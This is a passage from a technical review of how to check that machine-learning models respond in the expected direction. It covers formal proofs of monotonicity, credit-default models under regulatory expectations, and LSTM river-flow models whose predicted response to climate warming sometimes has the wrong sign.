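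Liu and colleagues train a network with a penalty on slopes that have the wrong sign, then check it for violations. If it fails, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. They applied this method to about 490,000 loans, with 28 inputs. They required that the predicted chance of default never fall as bankruptcies or the ratio of debt to income increased, and never rise as credit score, income or length of employment increased. The certified network predicted 65.2% of outcomes correctly, compared with 62.1% to 65.1% for other methods that produce monotone models. They did not report the accuracy of an unconstrained network, so the results do not show how much the guarantee reduced accuracy.

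Ensembles of decision trees also allow proofs. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (Kumar, 2026) tests models that predict where an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. Stronger shaking should not lower the predicted risk. Kumar translated the models into formulas for an SMT solver, as Sharma and Wehrheim did with their copy. Here the solver checks the model itself, so a proof that no violating pair exists shows that the model is monotone. The solver found a violation in an ordinary ensemble with 82.5% accuracy. It proved that an ensemble with monotone constraints had none, but that model was only 69.3% accurate.

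### How hard the proof can be

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, showed that checking whether a ReLU network is monotonic is co-NP-complete. A violating pair is therefore easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, for every network.

The 2026 paper gives a more explicit proof. Wurm starts with a logical formula and builds a network *g* that outputs zero for every input if no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. If some assignment does satisfy it, *g* outputs a positive number for at least one input. Wurm then adds an input *t* between 0 and 1 and makes the final output

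$$\text{ReLU}(g(z) - t).$$

If *g* is always zero, this output is zero for every *t* and never falls. If *g*(*z*) is a positive number *c* for some *z*, the output at that *z* falls from *c* to zero as *t* rises from 0 to *c*. The network is therefore monotone in *t* exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied. A fast check for monotonicity would also quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, and nobody knows a fast way to do that.

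Certifying robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input cannot change a network's classification, is in the same complexity class. Wurm concludes that the two tasks are equally hard in the worst case and that the same solvers can do both. Running times on a particular network may still differ. Liu and colleagues expect monotonicity to be harder to prove in practice, because it must hold over the whole input range, while robustness usually has to hold only near one input.

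Networks made of smooth units, such as the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$, are even harder to check. Wurm shows that the task is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomial equations and inequalities is true for all real numbers. Researchers generally believe that this is harder than any problem in co-NP. This difficulty helps explain why exact checkers are limited to networks with straight pieces. It does not affect a ReLU network that uses a sigmoid only to convert its final score into a probability. The sigmoid always rises, so the analyst can check the score instead.

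### What a lender can conclude

A violating pair proves that the model breaks the rule, and anyone can confirm it by running both applications through the model, but it doesn't show how many applicants are affected. When Sharma and Wehrheim let their search continue after the first violation, up to about a quarter of the pairs it generated were violations. But the solver had chosen those pairs because they broke the rule in the copied tree, so the share among real applicants could be far smaller.

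To estimate that share, the lender has to test a random sample of real applicants. Even if 5,000 independent tests find no violations, the true rate could be as high as 0.06%, or 600 in a million applicants.

A proof rules out violations, but only for the inputs it covers. If it assumes incomes of up to $200,000, it does not apply to someone who earns $250,000. Some proofs cover much less. In *veriFIRE* (2026), a study of a network that detects wildfires, each proof covers one background image and one fire over a stated range of intensities. The equivalent for a lender would be a proof about one applicant over a range of incomes.

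A proof also covers only the stated direction. Kumar's constrained ensemble never lowered its predicted risk when shaking increased, but it still predicted sliding in places where the water table was too deep for the ground to slide. Similarly, a proof about how a loan model responds to income doesn't show how it responds to employment or debt. The proof applies to one set of weights, so the lender needs a new proof whenever it retrains the model.

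## Credit default models: checking the assumed direction against data

A proof can show that a credit model follows an expected direction, but not that the direction is right. Lenders can investigate whether it is right because they eventually learn which borrowers repaid. They train models on these records to estimate each borrower's probability of default, and the estimates help them judge applications and decide how much capital to hold against losses. They expect the estimate to rise with late payments and with debt relative to income, and to fall as the credit score rises. If late payments lowered the estimate instead, some people would benefit from paying late, which a lender would struggle to justify to other customers or to a regulator.

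### What regulators require

Researchers often write that regulators prescribe these directions. Wurm does, and so do Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), who cite a 2007 Federal Reserve report in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*. The official texts now in force are less specific.

In the European Union, Article 174 of *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013) covers the statistical models that banks use to calculate their capital. A model must predict well and have no material biases, and its inputs must form "a reasonable and effective basis" for its predictions, but the article does not mention the direction in which an input should affect them.

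The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, notes in its guide to internal models (ECB, 2026) that another article requires estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". If the link between a model's inputs and output is not straightforward, the bank should use tools that show how each input relates to the output. The guide's section on machine learning does not prescribe monotonicity. But a bank whose model predicted lower risk as payments became later would have to explain why, and it can avoid this by using a monotone constraint, which prevents such predictions.

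American supervisors ask for less. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements. It replaced guidance from 2011 that papers on credit models still cite. The same update withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

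The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, part of the US consumer finance regulator's rules against lending discrimination, fixes a direction, but only for age. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, but applicants aged 62 or older must get at least as many points for it as the most favoured younger group. If a lender gives 10 points to people under 30 and 30 points to those aged 30 to 61, older applicants must get at least 30. The rule does not require the score to rise steadily with age, and it applies even if older applicants default more often.

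### A benchmark of five datasets

Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy a default model loses when its developer imposes the expected directions. Koklev built the models with XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, three popular programs for gradient boosting. This method adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

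| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training cases | Test cases | Default rate | Constrained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Credit | Credit card default | 21,000 | 9,000 | 22.1% | 9 of 23 |
| Polish Bankruptcy | Company bankruptcy | 7,352 | 3,151 | 4.7% | 41 of 64 |
| German Credit | Bad consumer loans | 700 | 300 | 30.0% | 4 of 20 |
| Give Me Some Credit | Payments 90 or more days late | 105,000 | 45,000 | 6.7% | 6 of 10 |
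| Lending Club | Default on loans arranged online | 829,347 | 225,277 | 20.0% | 3 of 8 |

For Lending Club, Koklev trained on loans from 2015 or earlier and tested on loans from 2017–2018, so the test resembles real use. Koklev split the other datasets at random.

Koklev assigned the directions from economic reasoning and earlier research, then compared them with the training data and checked that larger numbers meant more of the feature. For the Lending Club data, predicted risk could not rise with income or FICO score, a widely used American credit score, and could not fall as debt grew relative to income. Koklev left features with mixed evidence unconstrained, and gives age as an example because its effect is often U-shaped. An American lender that left age unconstrained would still have to check how its model treats applicants over 62.

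XGBoost and LightGBM enforce a direction by rejecting any split that would give the riskier side a lower prediction. They also limit later predictions so that further splits cannot undo this. CatBoost adjusts the trees' predictions after each round. If no tree's output falls as a feature increases, the sum of their outputs does not fall either.

### The price of monotonicity

Koklev trained each model with and without the constraints, on the same cases and with the same range of settings to choose from. The price of monotonicity is the percentage by which the constraints worsen a score:

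$$\text{price in AUC} = \frac{A_u - A_m}{A_u} \times 100\%, \qquad \text{price in Brier score} = \frac{B_m - B_u}{B_u} \times 100\% .$$

Here *u* marks the unconstrained model and *m* the monotone one. The AUC, written *A*, measures how well a model ranks borrowers by risk. It is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, so random guessing gives 0.5. *B* is the Brier score, for which lower is better. A negative performance loss from adding the constraints means that they helped.

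| Dataset | Average price in AUC | Average price in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Credit | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 2.4% | 12.9% |
| German Credit | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The averages are taken across the three programs, because results varied much less between programs than between datasets. To estimate the uncertainty, Koklev resampled each test set 1,000 times and scored both models on every sample. The change in AUC was statistically significant for 10 of the 15 combinations of dataset and program. In one case, the constraints produced a small but significant improvement of 0.2% in CatBoost's Brier score on Lending Club. Koklev used only one split per dataset, so the intervals do not show how much the loss in performance would vary with different training cases.

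The Polish companies are the exception, since performance fell substantially there. Koklev reads the Brier score as a measure of calibration, that is, of whether about 10% of the companies given a 10% risk actually fail. But the Brier score also gets worse when a model is less able to separate failing companies from healthy ones. That happened here, since a ranking measure that concentrates on the rare bankruptcies fell by 14–16%. AUC fell by only 2.4%, so a lender that looked at AUC alone would underestimate the damage.

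Koklev suggests that 41 constraints were too many for about 10,500 companies. Alternatively, some of the assumed directions may be wrong. For example, the constraints assume that risk never rises with the ratio of current assets to short-term debts. Current assets include stock, so the ratio can also be high because a company cannot sell its goods. Five datasets that differ in size, subject and number of constraints are too few to separate these explanations.

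### Forcing the model the wrong way

Koklev checked the assumed directions by training one more XGBoost model per dataset with every constraint reversed. Predicted risk in these models could only fall or stay flat as payments became later.

| Dataset | Loss of AUC, expected directions | Loss of AUC, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
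| Taiwan Credit | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 2.3% | about 3.7% |
| German Credit | 1.1% (not significant) | 2.5% (not significant) |

A reversed constraint still allows a flat response. If risk rises with late payments, the reversed model can do little better than ignore them, so its drop in performance roughly measures how much the constrained features contribute to prediction.

The 9.7% loss on Lending Club is larger than it looks, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. If the unconstrained model's AUC were 0.70, the reversed model's would be 0.63, which would remove about a third of the advantage over guessing. The loss is strong evidence that the data support the expected directions as a group. It does not show that raising a particular borrower's income would make default less likely, since the data record only who defaulted.

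On German Credit, the loss could easily be due to chance. The test set has only 300 cases, about 90 of them bad loans, which may be too few to detect a real effect. The model may also be able to get the information in the four constrained features from the other 16. Or an assumption may be doubtful, such as the one that people who have lived longer at their present address are safer borrowers, which is less obvious than the expectation about late payments. The result does not favour any of these explanations over the others.

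The Polish result was statistically significant but gives the assumed directions little support, because the reversed constraints reduced predictive performance only about 1.6 times as much as the expected ones. Koklev attributes this to the structure of the data, but also advises developers to reconsider their constraints when they reduce performance almost as much as reversed ones would. That advice seems to apply to the Polish constraints.

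Even a large loss does not support every direction separately, because Koklev reversed them all at once. Six of the nine Taiwan constraints concern late payments in different months, and these could account for the whole 5.6%. The other three are more doubtful:

- **Credit amount.** Koklev expects risk to rise with the credit limit. A larger limit increases what the bank can lose, but not necessarily the probability of default, and banks tend to give larger limits to customers they trust.
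- **Education.** Koklev expects less educated customers to default more often. This may hold on average without holding between customers who are alike in everything else.
- **Marital status.** The constraint assumes that single people and a group labelled "other" are riskier than married people. These are categories stored as numbers, with no natural order. An American lender could not use this constraint in any case, because the CFPB rules require the same standards for married and unmarried applicants.

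Reversing the constraint on one feature at a time would test each direction better, but it can miss the effect of features that overlap. If a developer reversed only the constraint on one month's repayment status, the model could rely on the other five months and perform almost as well. Constraints on closely related features therefore need to be reversed together, with the others unchanged.

The diagnostic is also not a fully independent test of economic theory. Koklev had already compared the directions with the training data, and on all datasets except Lending Club, the test cases were a random sample of the same records. On those datasets, directions that matched the training data were likely to match the test data too.

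### Noise or a real exception?

Koklev also plotted how predicted risk responded to two features, with a curve for each borrower in a sample and one for the average. In the unconstrained Taiwan model, predicted risk dipped at some points as the latest repayment delay grew longer. In the Lending Club model, it fluctuated as the FICO score rose. The constraints removed both regularity failures.

Koklev calls the Taiwan dips spurious but did not test them separately. On new cases, the constrained model's AUC was 0.8% lower than the unconstrained model's, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 1.3%. Removing only noise should not have lowered it, so some of what the nine constraints removed was probably real, though it may have involved education or credit limits rather than the dips.

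A developer could first count defaults on either side of a dip, using data other than the training data that suggested it. If 35% of 400 borrowers who are two months late default, compared with 30% of 100 borrowers who are three months late, the difference is about as large as its standard error, so it may well be due to chance.

A dip that remains after this test can still come from how the data were coded or collected. A repayment status code might mean something other than a length of delay, such as a card not used that month. Past lending decisions can also create a dip. Lending Club's records show outcomes only for loans that were made. If the company accepted people with low scores only when they had other strengths, those borrowers might default less often than people with slightly higher scores. The model would be right about them but misleading about an ordinary applicant with a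 low score. Comparing borrowers whose other features are similar would help if the records include the strengths that got them accepted.

The small overall loss in AUC on Lending Club does not show that the assumed direction holds for every borrower. A real exception affecting one borrower in a thousand would hardly change the AUC, but the constraint would still assign those borrowers the wrong risk. A lender might accept this error for late payments if it believes that nobody should benefit from paying later.

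### When 70% of the curves rise

An earlier check shows that an average curve can mislead. In 2018, Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on 9,861 credit records from a competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. The organisers had encouraged participants to make their models monotone in 16 features. To check whether the network was monotone in those features, the researchers trained a simpler model to copy its outputs. The simpler model adds up one curve per feature, so each curve shows the direction of that feature's effect.

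Fifteen of the 16 curves sloped in the expected direction. The exception was the curve for months since the applicant last opened a credit account. Predicted risk should have fallen as the months increased, but it rose throughout. Three other ways of summarising the network, including partial dependence, gave the same result.

The researchers then tested the network by setting the feature to a series of values for every applicant, leaving the other features unchanged. Predicted risk rose for 70% of applicants, which they took as confirmation that the network was monotonically increasing on average. It did not rise for the other 30%, so the network was not monotone in this feature in either direction. These applicants were not visible in the average curve, just as Traveller C was not visible in the three travellers' average demand.

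Tan and colleagues report results for individual applicants only for the feature that failed, so the 15 features that seemed to pass could also each have a minority of applicants who differ from the overall result.

Some of the rising curves may also describe impossible applicants. The test changed the age of each applicant's newest account but not the number of accounts opened in the last 12 months. If an applicant opened two accounts in that time, the newest cannot be 20 months old. To find out whether the network had a sign error, the researchers would have to repeat the test using only values consistent with each applicant's other records.

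## River-flow models under warming: when experts and models disagree

Hydrologists have no records of how a river behaves in a much warmer climate, so they can't check an assumed direction against data as lenders can with past repayments. They can compare a model's response with what experts expect, but if the two disagree, the experts may be wrong. The experts' expectations also come partly from older models of the same rivers.

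### Two kinds of river model

A rainfall–runoff model predicts a river's flow from the weather over its basin, the area of land that drains into it. Traditional models, which hydrologists call conceptual or process-based, represent the basin as a few connected stores of water, such as snow, soil and groundwater. Simple formulas calculate how much water moves between the stores, into the air and into the river. GR4J, a widely used example, has only four adjustable numbers, which the modeller sets for each basin by fitting the model to recorded flows.

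The main newer alternative is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a neural network for sequences. It reads the weather one day at a time, typically for the past year, and updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t .$$

Here $c_t$ is the memory after day *t*, and $g_t$ is new information computed from that day's weather and the network's previous output. The entries of $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much old memory to keep and how much new information to add. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. One entry of $c_t$ might behave like a snowpack, growing on cold, wet days and shrinking on warm ones. But training determines what the entries represent, and the standard design doesn't require the water leaving the basin to match the water that entered it.

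Developers usually train one LSTM on hundreds of basins at once and describe each basin with fixed inputs, such as its elevation and soil. These networks tend to predict held-out flows better than traditional models do. A common score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (\hat Q_t - Q_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t - \bar Q)^2},$$

where $\hat Q_t$ is the predicted flow on day *t*, $Q_t$ is the recorded flow and $\bar Q$ is the average recorded flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

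### What warming should do to a river

Over many years, the amount of water stored in a basin usually changes little, so the average flow is roughly precipitation minus evaporation, including the water that plants release. Suppose a basin receives 1,000 mm of rain a year and loses 600 mm to evaporation, leaving 400 mm for the river. If warming raises evaporation by 5% and the rain stays the same, the flow falls to 370 mm, a drop of 7.5%.

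Warming should reduce river flow in a basin without snow. In a snowy basin, it should also change the timing of the flow, because more winter precipitation falls as rain and the snow melts earlier.

| Change | Warm basin without snow | Snowy basin |
|---|---|---|
| More precipitation, same temperature | Flow rises, mostly during storms | Flow rises, mostly when snow melts |
| Higher temperature, same precipitation | Flow falls, mostly in summer | Flow rises in the colder months and early spring, then falls because the snow runs out sooner |

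On some days, a model can be right to predict higher flow under warming. Warming can make a flood smaller, and a smaller flood travels more slowly, so the peak arrives later and the river can be slightly higher for a short time afterwards. Counting those days as violations would penalise a model for getting the physics right.

The expectation about warming is also less certain than the one about rain. Reichert, Ma and colleagues note in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (2024) that past records provide less evidence for it, because warming has usually come with more precipitation. In parts of northern Asia, runoff rose with temperature even though precipitation showed no significant trend, possibly because snow cover and vegetation changed. The expectation assumes that vegetation and soil stay the same, which is more reasonable for one degree of warming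 than for six.

### Three models and twelve basins

Reichert and colleagues selected 12 basins from a collection of 671 across the United States. Four were low-lying and warm, four very high and cold, and four in between. They kept only basins that every model fitted well, so a poor fit cannot explain a wrong response in these basins. The models' NSE was at least 0.82 over the 15 years used for fitting and at least 0.67 over the next 15. Because the basins are not a random sample, the results do not provide a violation rate for American rivers in general.

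The researchers compared an LSTM, trained on all 671 basins, with two traditional models, HBV and a version of GR4J with a snow store. They applied a metamorphic test, first raising all precipitation *P* by 10% and then, separately, raising every temperature *T* by 1 °C:

$$\Delta Q_P = Q(1.1P,\, T) - Q(P,\, T), \qquad \Delta Q_T = Q(P,\, T + 1) - Q(P,\, T).$$

Real climate change alters both inputs together, but changing one at a time makes the expected response easier to state.

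Using several models allows four possible outcomes, depending on whether the models respond as the experts expect and whether they agree with one another.

| | Models agree with one another | Models differ |
|---|---|---|
| **All respond as expected** | The predictions deserve more trust | The direction is plausible, but the test cannot show which size is right |
| **Some or all respond unexpectedly** | All the models share a fault, or the experts are wrong | At least some of the models or their training probably need revision |

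The results would be hardest to interpret if all the models agreed with one another but contradicted the experts. In that case, Reichert and colleagues recommend looking for mechanisms the experts may have overlooked and for faults common to all the models. This did not happen in their study, but a related problem did. The traditional models and the experts' expectations draw on similar knowledge, so even when they agree, both could be wrong in the same way.

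All three models passed the rain test in every basin. In the warm basins, their responses were also similar in size. In the very high basins, the LSTM's response was much smaller and smoother than those of the other two models, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth.

The models also passed the warming test in the high and intermediate basins, although the LSTM's response was again generally smaller and smoother. In the warm basins, the traditional models predicted lower flow, apart from brief rises when a flood peak shifted, but the LSTM often predicted higher flow, especially during floods. These increases are hard to explain physically, since the test added no rain and warmer air should increase evaporation.

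### How the choice of training basins changed the sign

Reichert and colleagues considered whether the LSTM might be right. It was trained on data from hundreds of basins, so it might have learned how vegetation and soil differ between cooler and warmer places. Traditional models keep those properties fixed.

They retrained the LSTM in several ways to test how stable its response was. First, they removed some of the fixed inputs, including elevation, which can act as a substitute for temperature, and recorded average precipitation, which becomes inconsistent with a basin's weather when an analyst adds rain. This did not solve the problem. Next, they trained the network on progressively smaller sets of low-lying basins, using five random seeds for each. Warming still mostly raised the predicted flow with the largest set, but mostly reduced it with the smallest, which contained only basins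 with an average elevation below 300 metres.

The researchers measured disagreement between two models as the root-mean-square difference between their responses. They counted the difference as zero when both responses had the same sign, and left out periods when the responses were below 0.1 mm a day. The measure reflects both the size and the frequency of contradictions. The LSTM disagreed less with the traditional models at each stage as the training set became more focused on low-lying basins.

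All these versions of the LSTM fitted the recorded flows very well, yet they predicted opposite changes in flow for the same rivers under the same warming. At least one must therefore be wrong, whatever the experts think, but it is harder to tell which. Reichert and colleagues favour the network trained on low-lying basins because it agrees with the expected response. That is reasonable, but it relies on the expectation that the unexpected result had called into question.

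In the mountains, warm days melt snow and so raise river flow. One plausible explanation is that a network trained on both mountain and lowland basins applies part of this pattern where there is no snow. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but does not isolate the cause.

The result is an exception to the rule that more training data improve a neural network. Adding the mountain basins did not worsen the fit, but it made the network's response to warming in the lowlands worse. Shrinking the training set even further worsened both fit and prediction.

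### More runoff in a warmer California

In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, Wi and Steinschneider (2024) describe a 2022 experiment in which they found a similar problem in total flows over several years. They trained an LSTM on 15 California basins and compared it with three traditional models. The LSTM was the most accurate, with an average NSE of 0.86 against 0.79 for the best traditional model.

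They then warmed the recorded weather by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C, leaving the precipitation unchanged, and calculated each basin's runoff ratio, the total flow divided by the total precipitation. A model failed in a basin if this ratio rose at any of the four warming steps. All three traditional models passed in all 15 basins, but the LSTM failed in 6 (40%).

They considered whether the LSTM could be right. If snow melts earlier, more water reaches the river in winter, when little evaporates, so the annual flow might rise. They judged this unlikely because several studies of real rivers had linked warming to a lower runoff ratio.

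An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the country did better, with violations in 27 basins (5%). All 27 were in the West, and 17 of them had some permanent snow or ice. Some of these predictions may be correct, because a melting glacier can feed a river for years before it disappears. Others were in parts of southern California and Arizona with little or no snow, where the researchers knew of no process that could raise the flow.

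A more varied training set therefore seems to have helped in one study and hurt in the other. Both results can be true because one concerns total flow over several years and the other concerns changes within the year in a few warm basins. An LSTM can wrongly predict more water during floods and still predict less over the whole year. The networks in the two studies also had different inputs.

Wi and Steinschneider also gave the California LSTM evaporation estimates from each of three traditional models as an extra input. The violations disappeared with one model's estimates but increased with those from either of the other two. Adding physical knowledge from another model helps only if that model represents the relevant process correctly.

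### The right sign with a suspect size

In their 2024 study, Wi and Steinschneider turned to the size of the response. They trained an LSTM and three traditional models on basins around the Great Lakes, 141 for training and 71 for testing. Each model received an estimate of potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate if the ground never ran dry. Hydrologists have several formulas for this quantity, and the study used two of them. The Hamon formula depends on the number of daylight hours *D* and the temperature *T* in °C:

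$$E_H = 35.8\, D\, \frac{e(T)}{T + 273.2},$$

where *e*(*T*) is the pressure of water vapour in saturated air, which increases steeply with temperature. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the energy available for evaporation:

$$E_{PT} = 1.1\, \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + \gamma} \cdot \frac{R}{\lambda}.$$

Here *R* is the net energy the ground receives from radiation, λ is the energy needed to evaporate a given amount of water, Δ is the slope of *e*(*T*), and γ is nearly constant. Warming increases Δ, but the fraction Δ/(Δ + γ) cannot exceed 1, so temperature has a limited effect. If the temperature rises from 10 to 14 °C and radiation stays the same, the Hamon estimate increases by about 28% and the Priestley–Taylor estimate by about 10%.

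The two formulas give similar averages for the past because warm periods were also sunny. Earlier studies found that formulas based mainly on temperature greatly overestimate the future increase in evaporation, since climate change is expected to raise temperatures much more clearly than sunlight. A realistic river model should therefore predict much less water loss under the Priestley–Taylor estimate than under the temperature-based one.

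Wi and Steinschneider trained every model once with each formula, then warmed the weather by 4 °C while keeping precipitation and incoming sunlight unchanged. With the Hamon estimate, the median loss of flow was between 17% and 25% for every model. With the Priestley–Taylor estimate, the three traditional models lost only 6–9%, but the LSTM lost 20%, close to its loss with Hamon. The LSTM would pass a sign check on average flow in both cases, but a water manager who used it might prepare for a loss two or three times too large.

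The researchers concluded that the LSTM had learned to associate water loss with temperature and made little use of the evaporation estimate. The two inputs were strongly correlated in the training data (0.83 for the Priestley–Taylor version), so a network could fit past flows well by relying on either. This is the same problem as in the railway example, where price and speed always rose together.

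The LSTM trained on 531 basins provided more evidence for this explanation. It takes sunlight as an input instead of an evaporation estimate, and it predicted a median loss of 25% for its 29 basins in the Great Lakes region. To see what it could have learned, Wi and Steinschneider compared pairs of basins across the country with almost the same average precipitation. When one basin was 4 °C warmer than the other, it had about 20% less flow on average. The warmer basin's potential evapotranspiration was about 20% higher, but it also received about 9% more sunlight. A network that attributed the whole difference in flow to temperature would predict a loss of about 20% from 4 °C of warming, even with no extra sunlight.

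With sunlight unchanged, 4 °C of warming would raise potential evapotranspiration in these basins by a median of 11.5%. If flow fell in proportion, the loss would be about 11.5% instead of 20%. This rough estimate is closer to the traditional models' 6–9% than to the network's 25%.

The evidence is indirect because it concerns patterns in the data, not the calculations inside the network. A further test would be to raise only the sunlight and see whether the network's response is too weak. The 6–9% is an estimate from the traditional models rather than a measurement. These models convert potential evapotranspiration into water loss by design, so the estimate depends on the formula used to calculate potential evapotranspiration and on the assumption that sunlight will not change.

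### Building in a limit on water loss

Wi and Steinschneider also tested two networks with physical constraints. The first, an existing design, tracks every millimetre of precipitation and sends it to storage, to the river or to a "trash cell" for lost water. It responded to warming in much the same way with either formula because, although it conserved water, it could still send any amount to the trash cell.

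Their own version adds a limit based on potential evapotranspiration. If $h_D$ is the amount in the trash cell and $h_1, \dots, h_{D-1}$ are the amounts released to the river, the predicted flow is

$$Q = \sum_{d=1}^{D-1} h_d + \max(0,\; h_D - E),$$

where *E* is the potential evapotranspiration for that day. Any loss above *E* goes back into the river. This network closely followed the traditional models under both formulas, and its accuracy in new basins was similar to that of the standard LSTM. Its water losses also matched satellite-based estimates of evaporation much better than those of the network that only conserved water, even though neither had trained on such estimates.

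The limit assumes that water leaves the basin only through the river or by evaporation. This is reasonable for the basins in the study, but not where people divert a lot of water or much of it flows underground into a neighbouring basin.

### Which inputs should change with the temperature?

The Great Lakes networks receive each basin's long-term average temperature as a fixed input, along with the daily weather. In the main test, Wi and Steinschneider warmed only the daily weather, so the two inputs contradicted each other. When they also updated the average temperature and related inputs, the standard LSTM and both constrained networks predicted *more* flow in 15–40% of the basins, depending on the network and the formula.

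Updating the averages makes the inputs consistent, but it can also take them outside the range of the regional networks' training data, which came from a single region. For these networks, getting the correct sign in the main test depended on whether the averages were updated. The LSTM trained on 531 basins gave stable predictions in both cases. An analyst should report results with and without the update.

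For some features of a river, experts have no clear direction to test. Wi and Steinschneider also examined low flows, the average of the lowest 30% of daily flows. With the Priestley–Taylor estimate, two of the traditional models mostly predicted that warming would increase low flows, while the third model and the networks predicted a decrease. Because the traditional models disagreed, this result is not evidence for or against the networks.

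### Short warm spells in 672 basins

*Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models* (Bayati, Ameli and Razavi, 2026) is a larger study that used short disturbances instead of permanent warming. It examined an LSTM in 672 North American basins where the model predicted flow well, and estimated how the predictions responded over time to an isolated pulse in precipitation, temperature or potential evapotranspiration. In over 70% of the mainly rain-fed basins, a short-term rise in temperature went with higher predicted flow and a faster response, even without rainfall. In snowy basins, the LSTM frequently used potential evapotranspiration as a stand-in for whatever melts the snow, so a quantity that should indicate water loss appeared to add water to the river.

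This suggests that Reichert and colleagues' result was not peculiar to their four warm basins. But the 70% does not show how large the increases were or whether annual flow also rose. Basins fed mainly by rain can still get some snow, and a model would be right to predict higher flow for a few days when a warm spell melts it.

Bayati and colleagues suggest several causes. Temperature and flow may follow the same seasons without one driving the other. Training on rainy and snowy basins together may mix their patterns, as the retraining experiment also suggested. The network may learn a simple correlation that predicts well, or important inputs may be missing. For example, if warm winter days often follow storms that the rainfall data underestimate, a network could use the warmth as a sign of the missing rain. This would improve its predictions of past flows, but its prediction would be wrong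 when an analyst raised only the temperature.

### The case for using LSTMs in climate studies

Other hydrologists argue that LSTMs are better for predicting the effects of climate change. Martel, Brissette and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adequacy of traditional hydrological models for climate change impact studies*, compared four traditional models with two LSTMs in 148 snow-affected basins in northeastern North America. They trained one LSTM on those basins only, and the other, which they call continental, on those basins plus 1,000 more, most of them further south.

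Their argument is based partly on the range of the training data. The 148 basins have average annual temperatures of 0.5 to 11.1 °C, and the additional basins range from 9.1 to 21.8 °C. If a basin warms from 6 to 12 °C, the continental LSTM has already learned from places with similar temperatures, while a traditional model fitted only to that basin's past has to extrapolate. The continental LSTM was also the most accurate on recent flows, with a median NSE of 0.76, compared with about 0.71 for the regional LSTM and 0.63 for the best traditional model.

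The researchers then ran each model with 3 or 6 °C of warming, or with 20% more or less precipitation. Annual flow was less sensitive to warming in the continental LSTM than in the traditional models, but more sensitive in the regional LSTM. Both LSTMs predicted especially large changes in autumn. The researchers made two comparisons with real rivers to judge which responses were more realistic.

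The first comparison used elasticity, the percentage change in flow for each 1% change in precipitation. When precipitation rose by 20%, the continental LSTM's flow rose by a median of 31.1%, an elasticity of about 1.55. The regional LSTM had an elasticity of 1.51, and the three best traditional models ranged from 1.65 to 1.77. An earlier study had estimated elasticity from records of 20 rivers in the region.

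| Source of the estimate | Basins with elasticity below 2 | Basins with elasticity below 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Records of 20 rivers | 95% | 75% |
| Continental LSTM | 92% | 37% |
| Regional LSTM | 89% | 48% |
| Three best traditional models | 76–83% | 7–23% |

The LSTMs were closer to the records on both measures. However, the fourth traditional model, the simplest and least accurate of all, had elasticities similar to the LSTMs', so a realistic elasticity is not strong evidence of a good model. Also, this comparison concerns precipitation, whereas the main dispute is about temperature.

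In the second comparison, Martel and colleagues looked for places that already have the climate that a basin is expected to have by the end of the century. For each of the 148 basins and each of 22 climate models, they found the ten basins among the additional 1,000 that were most similar in area and in monthly and annual temperature and precipitation. They then compared each river model's predicted future flow through the year with the average recorded flow in those ten basins. The continental LSTM came closest overall and the regional LSTM came second. The differences were small but statistically significant.

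This is the most direct evidence for LSTMs, but it has two weaknesses. One is that the continental LSTM had trained on the same 1,000 basins that supplied the matches, which gave it an advantage in reproducing their flows. That advantage cannot fully explain the result, since the regional LSTM had not trained on those basins and still beat the traditional models.

The other weakness is that the researchers did not match the basins on sunlight. A basin much further south may have the right temperature and rainfall but receive more sun, so more water evaporates there than would from the northern basin after warming. According to Wi and Steinschneider, LSTMs confuse these two situations. The comparison could therefore reward a model for making this mistake. On the other hand, a southern basin has vegetation suited to a warmer climate. The northern basin may eventually acquire similar vegetation,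 a change that traditional models usually ignore.

### Why the two studies can both be right

The two studies compare their LSTMs with different kinds of traditional model. All four of Martel and colleagues' traditional models estimate potential evapotranspiration with temperature-based formulas. Wi and Steinschneider found that such formulas can make traditional models lose far too much water under warming. An LSTM can therefore lose less water than Martel and colleagues' models and still lose too much.

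The types of basin also differ. Martel and colleagues studied snow-affected basins. The LSTM in Reichert and colleagues' study passed the warming test in high, snowy basins but gave responses with the wrong sign in warm basins with little snow. Evidence that an LSTM works well in Quebec would not show that it responds correctly in a warm lowland.

### What would decide between them

A useful experiment would repeat Martel and colleagues' comparison with traditional models that use an energy-based formula and an LSTM that receives sunlight as an input. The matching basins would need similar sunlight as well as similar temperature and precipitation, and the LSTM would have to train without data from those basins. If the LSTM still came closest to the recorded flows, the case for using it would be much stronger. If its advantage disappeared, the original result probably came from the extra sunlight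 or from the LSTM's training on the matching basins.

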